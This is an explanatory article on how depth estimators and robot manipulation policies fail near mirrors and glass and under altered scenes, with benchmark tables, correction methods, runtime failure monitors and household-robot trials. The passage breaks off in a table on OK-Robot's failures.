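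Some networks, such as Metric3D v2 and MapAnything, predict distances in metres directly. But many tests do not check whether a network gets the scale right. Before scoring, they multiply all the predicted depths in a picture by one number and add another, choosing the two numbers that best fit the true depths. A working robot cannot make this correction because it does not have the true depths.

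### The false room behind a mirror

Imagine a camera facing a wall mirror 2 metres away, with a chair 1.5 metres in front of the mirror and slightly to one side. Along the camera's line of sight, the layout looks like this:

camera → 2 m → mirror → 1.5 m → apparent chair

Light from the chair travels 1.5 metres to the mirror and then about 2 metres to the camera. It arrives as if it had come straight from a chair 3.5 metres away, behind the wall. Everything else in the room also appears as far behind the mirror as it is in front, so the reflections form a complete, reversed room.

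All three methods can put the chair in the wrong place. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a depth sensor's light travels by way of the mirror, so the sensor measures the length of that path. Matching fails because the apparent chair stays at the same point behind the wall when the camera moves, just as a real chair would. More views therefore reinforce the error, and a reconstruction can contain two copies of the room. *GIFT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network trained on ordinary photographs can also put the reflected room behind the wall.

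Glass causes a different error because most of the sensor's light passes through it. If a glass door is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 5 metres away, the light returns from the wall and the sensor records 5 metres. The robot's map then shows a clear path through the door. At other points on the glass, the sensor may get no reading.

### How networks learn the sensor's errors

Readings like these can end up as training labels. If the glass door is labelled as 5 metres away, a network that correctly predicts 2 metres is counted as 3 metres off, and training pushes its prediction towards the wall. *OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic cleaning often misses such labels, because they look like plausible depths rather than gaps or outliers. On a test set recorded with the same sensor, a network would score better for making the same mistake.

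Labels from reconstruction software have a similar weakness. Checking that several views agree removes many bad depth values, but the room that appears to lie behind a mirror can pass this check. In one example from *FoundSurface* (2026), a mirror and panes of glass on a wall caused VGGT to produce incorrect 3D points, and the surface reconstruction based on those points failed.

Researchers therefore need other ways to get correct depth labels for glass. For Booster, a set of indoor scenes with shiny and transparent objects, they painted the objects before measuring them. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (Wen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hand labels that record which points in a picture are closer to the camera, because people can judge that order reliably but cannot judge the distances.

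### Errors on glass and mirrors

Wen and colleagues tested ten depth models on 1,500 photographs of transparent objects. The models had to rank points on the frontmost surfaces by distance. The best, Depth Anything V2, ranked 70.4% of groups of four points correctly, and Metric3D V2 ranked 55.1% correctly. Guessing would get about 4% right.

Fan and colleagues used Booster to compare errors on glass and mirrors with errors over the whole image. The table gives average errors in millimetres, after the correction for scale described above. The last column shows the effect of their fine-tuning method, GIFT.

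| Model | All pixels | Glass and mirrors | Glass and mirrors, after GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 41.9 | 76.8 | 51.5 |
| VGGT | 33.2 | 74.4 | 61.6 |
| Metric3D V2 | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 28.4 | 61.0 | – |
| MoGe-2 | 24.2 | 34.1 | – |

For most models, the error on glass and mirrors was about twice the average. A gripper that closes 6 centimetres away from a wine glass will probably miss it. Averages over whole pictures can hide these errors. On ClearGrasp, a set of pictures of transparent objects, Liu and colleagues measured an average error of 2.9% of the true distance for Depth Anything 3 and 2.0% for VGGT. These averages are low because most pixels belong to opaque surfaces.

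### Simulated glass and corrected labels

Rendered labels do not have the sensor's errors, even on glass. Wen and colleagues used a form of domain randomisation to generate 15,300 indoor images in which almost any object could be made of glass. Fine-tuning Metric3D V2 on these images raised its score on groups of four from 55.1% to 75.2%, higher than any of the ten original models scored.

Liu and colleagues also corrected the labels on real images. They trained a large "teacher" network only on simulated scenes, so it never learned from a faulty sensor. For each real image, they scaled the teacher's depths to match the sensor's, discarded the pixels where the two differed most, and fitted the scale again. They then used the teacher's rescaled depths, instead of the sensor's, as labels for the whole image. They trained a small network, OptiGeo, on the relabelled images and on simulated ones,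 including 7,000 rendered for this purpose.

OptiGeo has 30 million parameters, a fortieth as many as VGGT. Its average error was 1.9% on ClearGrasp, compared with 2.0% for VGGT, and 4.36% on another set of transparent objects, compared with 4.39% for VGGT. The method's main benefit at this size is therefore that it gives about the same accuracy with a much smaller network. Two models designed for transparent objects did much worse on ClearGrasp, with errors of 7.7% and 10.6%.

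The difference from an ordinary depth sensor was much larger. A four-legged robot had to walk to a goal past transparent obstacles missing from its map. It succeeded in 10.0% of 60 trials with a RealSense depth camera, and in 78.3% with OptiGeo. The test is good evidence for using learned depth near glass, but not for choosing OptiGeo over other depth networks, because it included none. The robot needed a version of OptiGeo fine-tuned to output depth in metres, and the researchers warn that large glass doors and windows can still cause failures.

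GIFT needs no depth labels. Fan and colleagues kept the camera and a glass object or mirror still while they changed what was behind the glass or reflected in the mirror. The true depth of the surface stayed the same, so they trained the network to predict the same depth each time. They also trained it to match its original predictions outside the glass or mirror, because otherwise it could predict one constant depth everywhere. They collected 3,268 pictures for training and outlined the glass or mirror in each by hand. As the table shows, the error on glass and mirrors fell by a third for Depth Anything V2 but hardly changed for Metric3D V2.

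Another approach is to change the picture instead of the network. *SeeClear* (2026) describes a system that repaints transparent objects as opaque, then passes the edited picture to an existing depth model.

### Unfamiliar scenes and extra views

Ordinary rooms and buildings have become fairly easy for these models. Wang and colleagues measured the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within about 25% of the true depth. On ETH3D, which contains real indoor and outdoor scenes, VGGT scored 97.4%, Depth Anything 3 scored 99.6% and the largest VGGT-Ω scored 99.8%. On Sintel, an animated film with a lot of movement, the same models scored 79.2%, 86.1% and 93.5%, respectively. Depth Anything 3 also failed on some unusual videos. It estimated almost no camera movement in a video from a ski lift above a uniform snowfield, and it reconstructed the same tower several times when the drone filming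 the tower rolled during its approach.

A tolerance of 25% is far too loose for grasping. *Refin3R* (2026) reports stricter tests of a method that adds geometry calculated from several views to a network's prediction. The tests use recordings of clothed people and a dataset from a surgical robot. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are high only if most points lie well within the stated error.

| Method | People, 1 cm | People, 5 cm | Surgery, 1 mm | Surgery, 5 mm |
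|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 17.2 | 50.7 |
| VGGT-Ω | 42.0 | 81.6 | 17.7 | 54.0 |
| Refin3R with Depth Anything 3 | 75.1 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 87.4 |

The unfamiliar subjects may not be the main reason Depth Anything 3 scored low, because it also scored only 6.9 at 5 centimetres on ScanNet++, which shows ordinary rooms. Adding geometry helped there too, so networks that get the general layout right may still need matching for precise positions.

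Extra views do not always help. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) reports that VGGT and a similar network, Pi3X, produced inconsistent shapes when the camera positions covered a wide arc around an object, though VGGT-Ω was more robust. *Test3R* (2025) adapts DUSt3R to each new scene by making its predictions for different pairs of pictures agree. This reduced the average error on one set of rooms from 0.144 to 0.083 without new labels. The median error stayed at about 0.02, so the gain came mostly from removing large mistakes. However, agreement between views would not remove the false room behind a mirror.

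A robot can locate a mirror by looking for its frame, which is a real object at the same distance as the glass. *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026) mentions a method that finds the mirror's surface from points along its edge. The method used more than 30 pictures and becomes unreliable with one to three, so a robot would have to move around and take more pictures before relying on it.

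Adding a depth sensor to a camera helps only if the software can tell which readings to ignore. Yin and colleagues asked people and vision-language models about 1,011 pictures containing mirrors, glass and other reflective surfaces. Adding depth images raised people's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.7%. It made little overall difference to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, but that model's accuracy on questions about collision risk fell from 52.6% to 36.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best of the ten models reached 40.1% overall, even with depth images and the mirrors marked. Sonar might help with glass because sound bounces off it, but the researchers did not test sonar.

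### RoboDojo-Mirror

Errors in depth or position matter most when they change what a robot does. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced RoboDojo-Mirror, which measures how mirrors affect robot arms in simulation. The robots had to complete eight tasks, such as stacking blocks, inserting tubes and folding clothes. They did each task without a mirror, with one upright mirror, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and on a mirrored tabletop. The objects and the robot started in the same positions each time.

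The researchers tested five policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. They included WALL-OSS, a vision-language-action policy that turns images and an instruction directly into movements, and world action models such as VPP2, which also predict what the cameras will show next. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled the arms by issuing movement commands. None had extra training with mirrors. The table gives the success rates and the average drop in percentage points.

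| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the upright tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same shape. Judging from the paired results, WALL-OSS succeeded in about 26% of attempts with one panel and 22% with one mirror, while Awomo-0.5 succeeded in 23% and 16%. Most of the drop with one mirror therefore also occurred with a matte panel. With two panels, WALL-OSS succeeded in 34% of attempts and Awomo-0.5 in 39%, compared with 15% and 7% with two mirrors, so reflections made a much larger difference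 in the two-mirror tests.

Collisions do not explain most of that difference. In 77 cases, a policy succeeded both without a mirror and with the matching panels but failed with the mirror. In 47 of these, or 61%, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel. The share ranged from 50% to 88% depending on the policy and the number of mirrors. The researchers counted how often a robot touched a mirror but not how often it reached for a reflection, so these figures do not show that reaching for reflections was more common than hitting the mirror. They saw behaviour consistent with reaching for reflections, but other failures looked more like errors in locating the real object.

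The mirrored tabletop tests vision more directly because it adds no obstacle. All five policies did worse on it, by 17.5 to 62.5 points. In a closer study of three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of attempts on the mirrored table, its gripper closed and lifted without the object between its fingers, which never happened on the ordinary table. The experiments didn't include a different matte tabletop, so part of the drop could come from the surface being unfamiliar rather than reflective.

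Tests on a real robot arm showed a similar pattern. Across four tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Another policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 60.0%, 30.0% and 10.0% of trials under the same three conditions, respectively.

Touch can reveal a mirror that the cameras miss. In another simulated test, a T-shaped block lay against a mirror so that the block and its reflection looked like one object, and the robot had to push the block clear. Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts, repeatedly changing its movements after hitting the mirror. WALL-OSS succeeded in 18 of 45 attempts and VPP2 in 8 of 45. For two of the three block positions, VPP2 failed every time until the researchers let the simulated arm pass through the mirror, and then it succeeded every time, so it had probably kept trying to move through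 the glass.

Astra received camera images, the robot's position and feedback on each movement. This was enough for it to change course when the mirror blocked the arm, even without a special touch sensor. But in the main tests it touched a mirror in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two, so a real robot using this approach would have to move gently enough not to break the glass.

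## Robot arms in deliberately altered scenes

Policies such as π0.5, which did badly near mirrors, learn by copying people, a method called imitation learning. An operator steers a robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images, the arm's position and the operator's commands, which serve as the labels. During training, the policy receives the images, the arm's position and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the pot", and predicts the next few movements. Each movement is typically a small change in the gripper's position and angle, plus whether to open or close it.

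Developers usually make a vision-language-action policy (VLA) by training a vision-language model on a large mixture of robot recordings. Users then fine-tune the VLA for their own robot. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe 50 to 100 demonstrations as the standard amount for this fine-tuning.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, without producing a bounding box, object mask or distance estimate that an engineer could check. If the gripper closes beside a carrot it was meant to pick up, the engineer cannot tell whether the model mistook something else for the carrot, misjudged its position or repeated a familiar movement. The main way to find out is to change one thing in the scene and see whether the robot still succeeds.

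### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from the path the operators took, the next image looks slightly less like the training images, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Demonstrations rarely show how to recover, because skilled operators seldom drift that far.

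Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on a familiar path, and after its first mistake it never finds its way back. A mistake at the first of T steps spoils all T of them, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the worst case is about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. If the robot recovered immediately from every mistake, the totals would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

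Real policies usually do better than the worst case because they process new images every few movements and correct some of their errors. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tests, π0.5 still succeeded in about 90% of attempts when its estimate of the robot's orientation was wrong by as much as 4 degrees.

### Forty-two ways to change a task

The test scenes in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, closely resemble its training scenes, and several policies now succeed in more than 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) keeps the tasks but alters the scenes. It includes 22 fixed changes made before the robot starts and 20 that happen while the robot is working. The researchers tested 17 policies, some of them variants of the same design, on eight tasks. They also reviewed videos of every altered task to check that it was still possible.

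The table gives success rates in per cent. The columns for all policies are plain averages of the 17 published scores.

| Type of change | Example of a fixed shift | All policies, fixed | All policies, during the run | π0.5, fixed | π0.5, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Layout | Target in a new place | 44.8 | 43.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| Surroundings | Extra clutter | 74.5 | 63.1 | 83.9 | 58.1 |
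| Camera input | Camera in a new place | 47.1 | 77.6 | 43.3 | 86.6 |
| Timing of movements | Constant delay | 10.1 | 79.0 | 0.8 | 88.9 |
| Robot's own state | New starting position | 70.5 | 58.4 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Wording | Paraphrased instruction | 87.0 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 94.2 |

Comparing the fixed and running columns is risky because the categories don't cover the same changes in both. For example, a camera that starts in a new place counts as a change of camera input, but one that moves during the run counts as a change of surroundings.

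The very low timing score comes from a single fixed shift, such as a constant delay between the camera images and the robot's movements. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, while X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. The images looked normal in these tests, so this failure has little to do with recognising objects.

Success rates also varied widely within a category, which the averages don't show. Changes in geometry reduced π0.5's success rate far more than changes in appearance. The policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts when objects changed colour and 91.7% when the images were noisy or otherwise degraded. Its success rate was 73.3% when the target object had moved, 36.3% when the container or its support was at a different height, 17.5% when something restricted the arm's path, and 0% when the camera had moved.

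The high scores for paraphrased instructions are harder to interpret, because a policy can pass that test either by understanding the new sentence or by ignoring it. When the researchers replaced an instruction with meaningless words, policies made nearly the same movements as before. They also made grasping movements after the target had been removed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats these as examples, not as proof of memorisation, but they are a good reason not to read 87% as a measure of language understanding.

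Some pairs of changes lowered scores much more than either change alone. π0.5 scored 70.0% when the shape and position of an opening changed and 92.5% when an object's colour changed. If the two effects were independent, it would have scored about 65% with both changes, but it scored 12.5%. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% on the same pair. The test has eight tasks and all five scores are close to one in eight, so a problem shared by most of the combined scenes could also explain the drop, and this needs checking. Other combinations did little harm. With a new object colour, a new table texture and a change of lighting during the run, the same five policies scored 75% to 87%.

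### Blur, dim light and the stage at which a task fails

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, recorded how far the robot got before it failed, which a success rate does not show. They tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, on four simulated kitchen tasks, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They ran each task from 20 starting scenes and paired every altered run with an unaltered one that had the same objects, starting positions and random seed.

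The policy succeeded in 73.8% of the unaltered runs. The table shows the results for each change at three strengths. The last column gives the number of runs, out of 80, whose outcome differed from that of the matching unaltered run.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong | Outcomes changed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.713 | 18 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 25 |
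| Base shifted and turned, typically by 2, 5 or 10 cm and degrees | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.475 | 27 |
| Blur | 0.550 | 0.225 | 0 | 59 |

Performance fell steadily and severely with increasing blur. Dimmer light barely changed the average, though some tasks improved and others got worse. In the dimmest scenes, ten runs changed from success to failure and eight from failure to success. Many runs were probably close to failing anyway, so a slight difference in the images changed an early movement and the difference grew. The improvements therefore don't show that dim light helps with some tasks.

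The medium camera turn and the mildest blur each lowered success by 0.188, but they caused failures at different points in the task. Among runs that failed only after the change, 19% of those with the turned camera failed before completing the first stage, compared with 36% of those with the mildest blur. With the strongest blur, all 59 such runs failed before completing the first stage, because the robot could no longer see well enough to begin.

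These results come from one policy, GR00T N1.5, on tasks it was fairly good at. Wang and colleagues started with 16 tasks and kept the four on which it succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. They also tried two other policies, but in unaltered scenes one succeeded in only one of 40 runs and the other in two of 40, too few to measure any drop when the scenes were altered.

### When the camera or the robot has moved

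Li and colleagues built LIBERO-PoseShift to measure what happens when someone bumps a camera tripod or a mobile robot parks a few centimetres from its usual place. Moving the camera changes the picture but not the movements the robot should make. When the robot's base moves, the outside camera's picture barely changes, but every object is now in a different place relative to the robot. The policy gives its commands relative to the robot, so the correct commands change too.

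LIBERO's usual setup masks part of this problem because it describes the gripper's position and movements relative to the room, which in effect gives a moved robot its true location. A physical robot has no such information. When the researchers described positions relative to the robot's base instead, the largest base shifts lowered a publicly released π0.5 model's score by 22.0 points, compared with 10.5 under the usual setup.

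They then fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task, both in simulation and on a UR5e, a common industrial arm. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of ordinary fine-tuning and WACO, their method for correcting the shift. The simulated rates are for the largest shifts, of 5 to 10 centimetres with up to 10 or 15 degrees of rotation. Each real-robot rate covers 80 trials over four tasks.

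| What moved | Simulation, ordinary | Simulation, WACO | Real robot, ordinary | Real robot, WACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Camera | 67.5 | 84.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
| Base | 63.0 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| Both | 44.5 | 79.0 | 30.0 | 75.0 |

WACO uses a single colour and depth image to work out what has moved. The joint angles give the arm's exact shape and position relative to its base, so software can match a 3D model of the arm to the depth image and calculate where the camera is relative to the robot. But if the arm appears further to the right than usual, either the camera has moved left or the robot has moved right, and the arm must move differently in each case. To tell which has happened, WACO compares the scene with an earlier image of the empty table. If the table appears in its usual place, the camera has not moved, so the robot must have.

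WACO then redraws the camera image from the old viewpoint and converts the arm's position into the old coordinates. The policy receives roughly the view it was trained on, and WACO converts the policy's commands back before the robot carries them out. Because redrawn images have gaps and slight misalignments, the researchers also add these faults to the training images.

Correcting the geometry helped more than collecting more demonstrations. Across all the simulated shifts, WACO averaged 82.4% with 10 demonstrations per task, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 74.0% with 50. However, WACO needs a depth camera and must start from a calibrated setup. It checks whether its estimates imply that the base has tilted or left the floor, but in 240 simulated trials this check caught only 23 of 41 badly wrong estimates.

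Comparisons between benchmarks depend heavily on the size of the shift. The public π0.5 model succeeded in 82.5% of attempts with the largest camera shifts in LIBERO-PoseShift, but π0.5 scored zero with a moved camera in LIBERO-Pro2.0. LIBERO-PoseShift never shifts the robot's wrist camera, so the policy has a second view to rely on, whereas LIBERO-Pro2.0 varies which cameras it affects.

### Memorised positions, visual confusion or weak control?

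A robot may miss a carrot that has been moved because it fails to recognise the carrot, recognises it but can't reach it, or goes to a remembered place instead. In *Affordance Field Intervention*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the last of these failures, which they call a memory trap. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a carrot in a pot with a real arm, then moved the carrot and ran 20 trials in each position.

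| Carrot moved by | π0 | π0 with their correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10 cm along one axis | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 15 cm along the same axis | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 10 cm along the other axis | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 15 cm along the other axis | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 10 cm along both axes | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The carrot looked the same in every position, but the arm often went to where the carrot used to be, which is strong evidence of memorised positions. The arm did slightly better when the carrot moved along both axes. This may be because the demonstrations happened to cover that direction, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but with 20 trials it could also be chance.

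Across four tasks, π0 succeeded in 89% of trials under the original conditions, 74% after a change of colour, 45% when only the background had changed and 43% when objects had moved. Memorised positions can't be the only problem, because the objects were still in their original positions when only the background had changed. The unfamiliar background must have disrupted the policy's movements in some other way.

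The correction restores some of the components that a VLA leaves out. GPT-4o names the object needed at each stage, a segmentation model outlines it, and a depth camera locates it in 3D. Software then builds a map of the workspace that assigns low penalties to points near the target and high penalties to points near obstacles. If the gripper has almost stopped moving while still far from the target, the system treats this as a memory trap. It moves the gripper back to the lowest-penalty position it recently passed through, visits several promising points nearby, and uses the policy to generate possible movements from each. The robot carries out the movements with the lowest total penalty.

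This raised success with moved objects from 43% to 70% and with changed backgrounds from 45% to 79%, without retraining the policy. It also raised π0.5's average score on two sets of simulated tasks with moved objects, from 54.0% to 75.7% and from 56.4% to 73.2%. The robot still failed in 12 of 20 trials after a 10-centimetre move along one axis. Locating the carrot does not help much if the policy cannot then produce a suitable movement.

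An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives clearer evidence of visual confusion. During a task, an obstacle appeared on the arm's route but left another way round. In some runs, the researchers froze the camera images just before the obstacle appeared, for about an eighth of the length of a normal run. π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs with live images and 41% with frozen ones. Cosmos Policy, which is based on a video model, went from 9% to 50%. If the obstacle had simply blocked the arm, hiding it from the policy should not have helped. For four of the five policies tested, seeing the unexpected obstacle seems to have caused more failures than its physical presence did.

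The same benchmark shows that some of these weaknesses are easy to fix with extra training. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, with five kinds of change, and tested it on other tasks. Success with path obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with moved target objects it rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%, and with moved cameras from 8.1% to 20.8%. Average success rose by 22 points, about two thirds of which came from the improvement with obstacles. For moved cameras, the geometric correction in WACO looks more promising than this kind of fine-tuning.

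More frequent observation of the scene does not reliably help either. Policies usually carry out several movements between observations. When five policies observed the scene twice as often, their average success rate under five difficult changes rose from 21.6% to 24.1%, but at eight times as often it fell to 19.2%.

### Teaching a policy what to look at before how to move

Fine-tuning can itself make a policy more fragile. A policy fine-tuned on fifty demonstrations filmed on one table can easily learn shortcuts, and it can lose some of what it learned from broader data, as the object detectors did. In *RAFT*, Grover, Kolobov and Shah (2026) try to prevent this by splitting fine-tuning into two stages.

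In the first stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro annotates images from the demonstrations, so nobody has to label them by hand. These pseudo-labels can be boxes around the relevant objects, key points, the path of a movement, or descriptions of where things are. The policy learns to produce them using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to its vision and language layers, while its original parameters stay fixed.

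In the second stage, the researchers freeze the adapters and train most of the rest of the policy on the demonstrated movements. The adapters still affect how the policy processes an image, but this training cannot overwrite them.

They tested this with 50 demonstrations of putting toys in a bowl, using a single-arm robot set up for DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings. The starting policy was MolmoBot. The table gives success rates in per cent.

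| Test condition | Plain fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the demonstrations | 60 | 63 |
| Toys in new colours | 33 | 83 |
| Extra objects on the table | 25 | 75 |
| Different tabletop | 25 | 65 |
| Average of the three altered setups | 27.9 | 75.0 |

RAFT did better in the altered scenes than in the original one. The changes are unlikely to have made the task easier, so the individual percentages probably have a wide margin of error. But the gap between the two methods is large enough that this should not change the conclusion.

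A two-armed robot had to open a hinged box and put an object inside, using the π0.5 model fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations. Averaged over the original setup and four altered ones, the robot completed the task in 70.0% of trials with RAFT and 34.7% with plain fine-tuning. With plain fine-tuning, it usually opened the box but failed to place the object, so testing only the first step would have missed most of the difference.

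In simulation the benefit was much smaller. With 106 demonstrations, RAFT averaged 83% at picking and placing, compared with 80% for plain fine-tuning, and 39% at opening a drawer, compared with 29%. With only 25 demonstrations of picking and placing, the two methods tied at 46.2% under the original conditions.

The order of training mattered more than the annotations. When Grover and colleagues trained on annotations and movements at the same time, average success at picking and placing fell to 63%, well below the rate for plain fine-tuning. When they kept the two stages but let the adapters change in the second, average success was 74%.

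They also trained a simple classifier to identify which of seven objects the robot was handling from the policy's internal features. The classifier was right about 52% of the time with RAFT and 45% with plain fine-tuning, compared with 14% for guessing. The policy's attention was also more focused on the objects and gripper with RAFT than with plain fine-tuning. Such tests give some indication of what a VLA has recognised, but its features can contain information that doesn't affect how the arm moves.

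### Raising an alarm before the robot fails

Since no policy succeeds every time, it would help to detect when a run is going wrong. Sinha and colleagues recommend runtime monitors for this purpose. SAFE, a 2025 method, uses a small network that takes in a VLA's internal features at each step and outputs a warning score, which estimates the risk that the run will fail. The network learns from earlier runs that people have labelled as successes or failures.

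The engineers then have to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction chooses this threshold from a separate set of runs, called calibration runs, in a way that limits false alarms. Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful calibration runs, and the engineers note the highest warning score in each. Sorted from lowest to highest, the last five are

0.57, 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.71.

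The engineers will accept a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, so α = 0.1. They take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.66. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.66 only if it comes 19th or 20th, a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

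The guarantee on false alarms holds however good or bad the warning score is, but it doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch. With a useless score, the monitor would still have the promised rate of false alarms but would miss most failures. SAFE improves on the simple version by varying the threshold over the course of a run, because a score that is normal near the end may be worrying at the start.

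The argument no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose clutter on the table raises every warning score by 0.1, even in runs that succeed. A successful run that would have peaked at 0.57 now peaks at 0.67 and sets off the alarm. With that increase, five of the 19 calibration runs would have set off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is about one in four instead of one in ten. If a change lowers the scores instead, the robot will raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. The engineers cannot tell which has happened without new runs whose outcomes they know.

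To deal with this, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions in advance by adding distracting objects, rewording instructions, or both, and runs the policy again. It uses the resulting runs to train the warning score and set the threshold. The table compares how well SAFECAST and SAFE predict failures. Each score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over nine values of α.

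| Robot and policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four cases, and it also separated successes from failures better on a second measure that considers false alarms directly. But on the real robot with π0, it had a lower F1 score than a monitor that always predicts failure. Such a monitor scores well because about 58% of those runs failed, although it would be useless in practice because it would stop every run. SAFECAST's lower score still shows that it missed many failures or raised many false alarms with this policy.

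Real calibration runs are also scarce. The original set for π0 on the real robot had only 14 successes, so the simple rule above cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15, or about 7%. The altered scenes added nine more successes. Simulation can supply some of the missing data. A warning score trained entirely on simulated runs, with a threshold set from real ones, worked better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs.

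Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the formal guarantee. Its threshold now reflects clutter and rewording, but the next scene may differ in a way nobody anticipated.

An alarm is also useful only if the robot has a better response than continuing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared three responses to changes during a run. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, but lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. Moving the arm back to its position before the change made little difference for the other four policies. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five, by 17 to 41 points. The simulator supplied the exact time of each change, so a robot that has to detect the change itself would probably gain less from pausing.

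## Household robots in homes they have not seen

The tests on robot arms changed one or two things at a time. In an unfamiliar home, the furniture, floor plan, lighting and objects all differ from the training data at once, and the robot has to move around to reach the objects. Three trials since 2024 have tested how well robots cope with this. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) combined ready-made vision models into a robot that fetches objects. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy on data from many homes and other sources. In September 2026 the company Figure tested Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots, in 30 rented homes. The developers ran and judged all three trials themselves.

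| | OK-Robot | π0.5 | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 10 for testing | About 104 for training, others for testing | 30 for testing |
| Tasks | Move a named object to a named place | Clean kitchens and bedrooms | Collect toys, fold towels, make beds |
| Data from each test home | A short phone scan | None for training | None for training |
| Measure of success | One object picked up and delivered | Comparison with a model trained in the test homes | The whole chore, with no partial credit |
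| Result | 58.5% | Close to that model | 56% |

The two percentages are not comparable because OK-Robot succeeded if it moved a single object, whereas Helix 2.5 had to put away as many as 15 toys.

### OK-Robot: a chain of ready-made models

OK-Robot runs on Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and uses existing models without further training. Someone films the room with an iPhone that also records depth, which takes less than a minute. An open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT, draws boxes around the objects in each frame, and the Segment Anything Model turns the boxes into masks. Software then uses the depth data to place the masked pixels in 3D, and stores CLIP features for each 5-centimetre cube that contains part of an object. When a user asks for a "green water bottle", CLIP turns the phrase into features too, and the robot drives to the cube that matches best.

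Once the robot reaches the bottle, it takes a new colour and depth image. AnyGrasp, a pre-trained grasping model, generates possible grasps for everything in view, and a segmentation model discards those that are not on the bottle. The robot carries out the best remaining grasp, finds the destination the same way it found the bottle, and opens its gripper above that spot.

In each home, Liu and colleagues chose 10 to 20 objects that would fit in the gripper. GPT-4V named them, so that the researchers could not favour wordings that worked. The robot succeeded in 58.5% of 171 attempts. The winner of a 2023 competition on a similar task had succeeded in 33%.

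The researchers then tidied each home twice. They removed clutter, excluded objects with ambiguous names and moved others within easy reach. The table shows the share of attempts that failed at each stage.

| Stage | Home as found | After one clean-up | After two |
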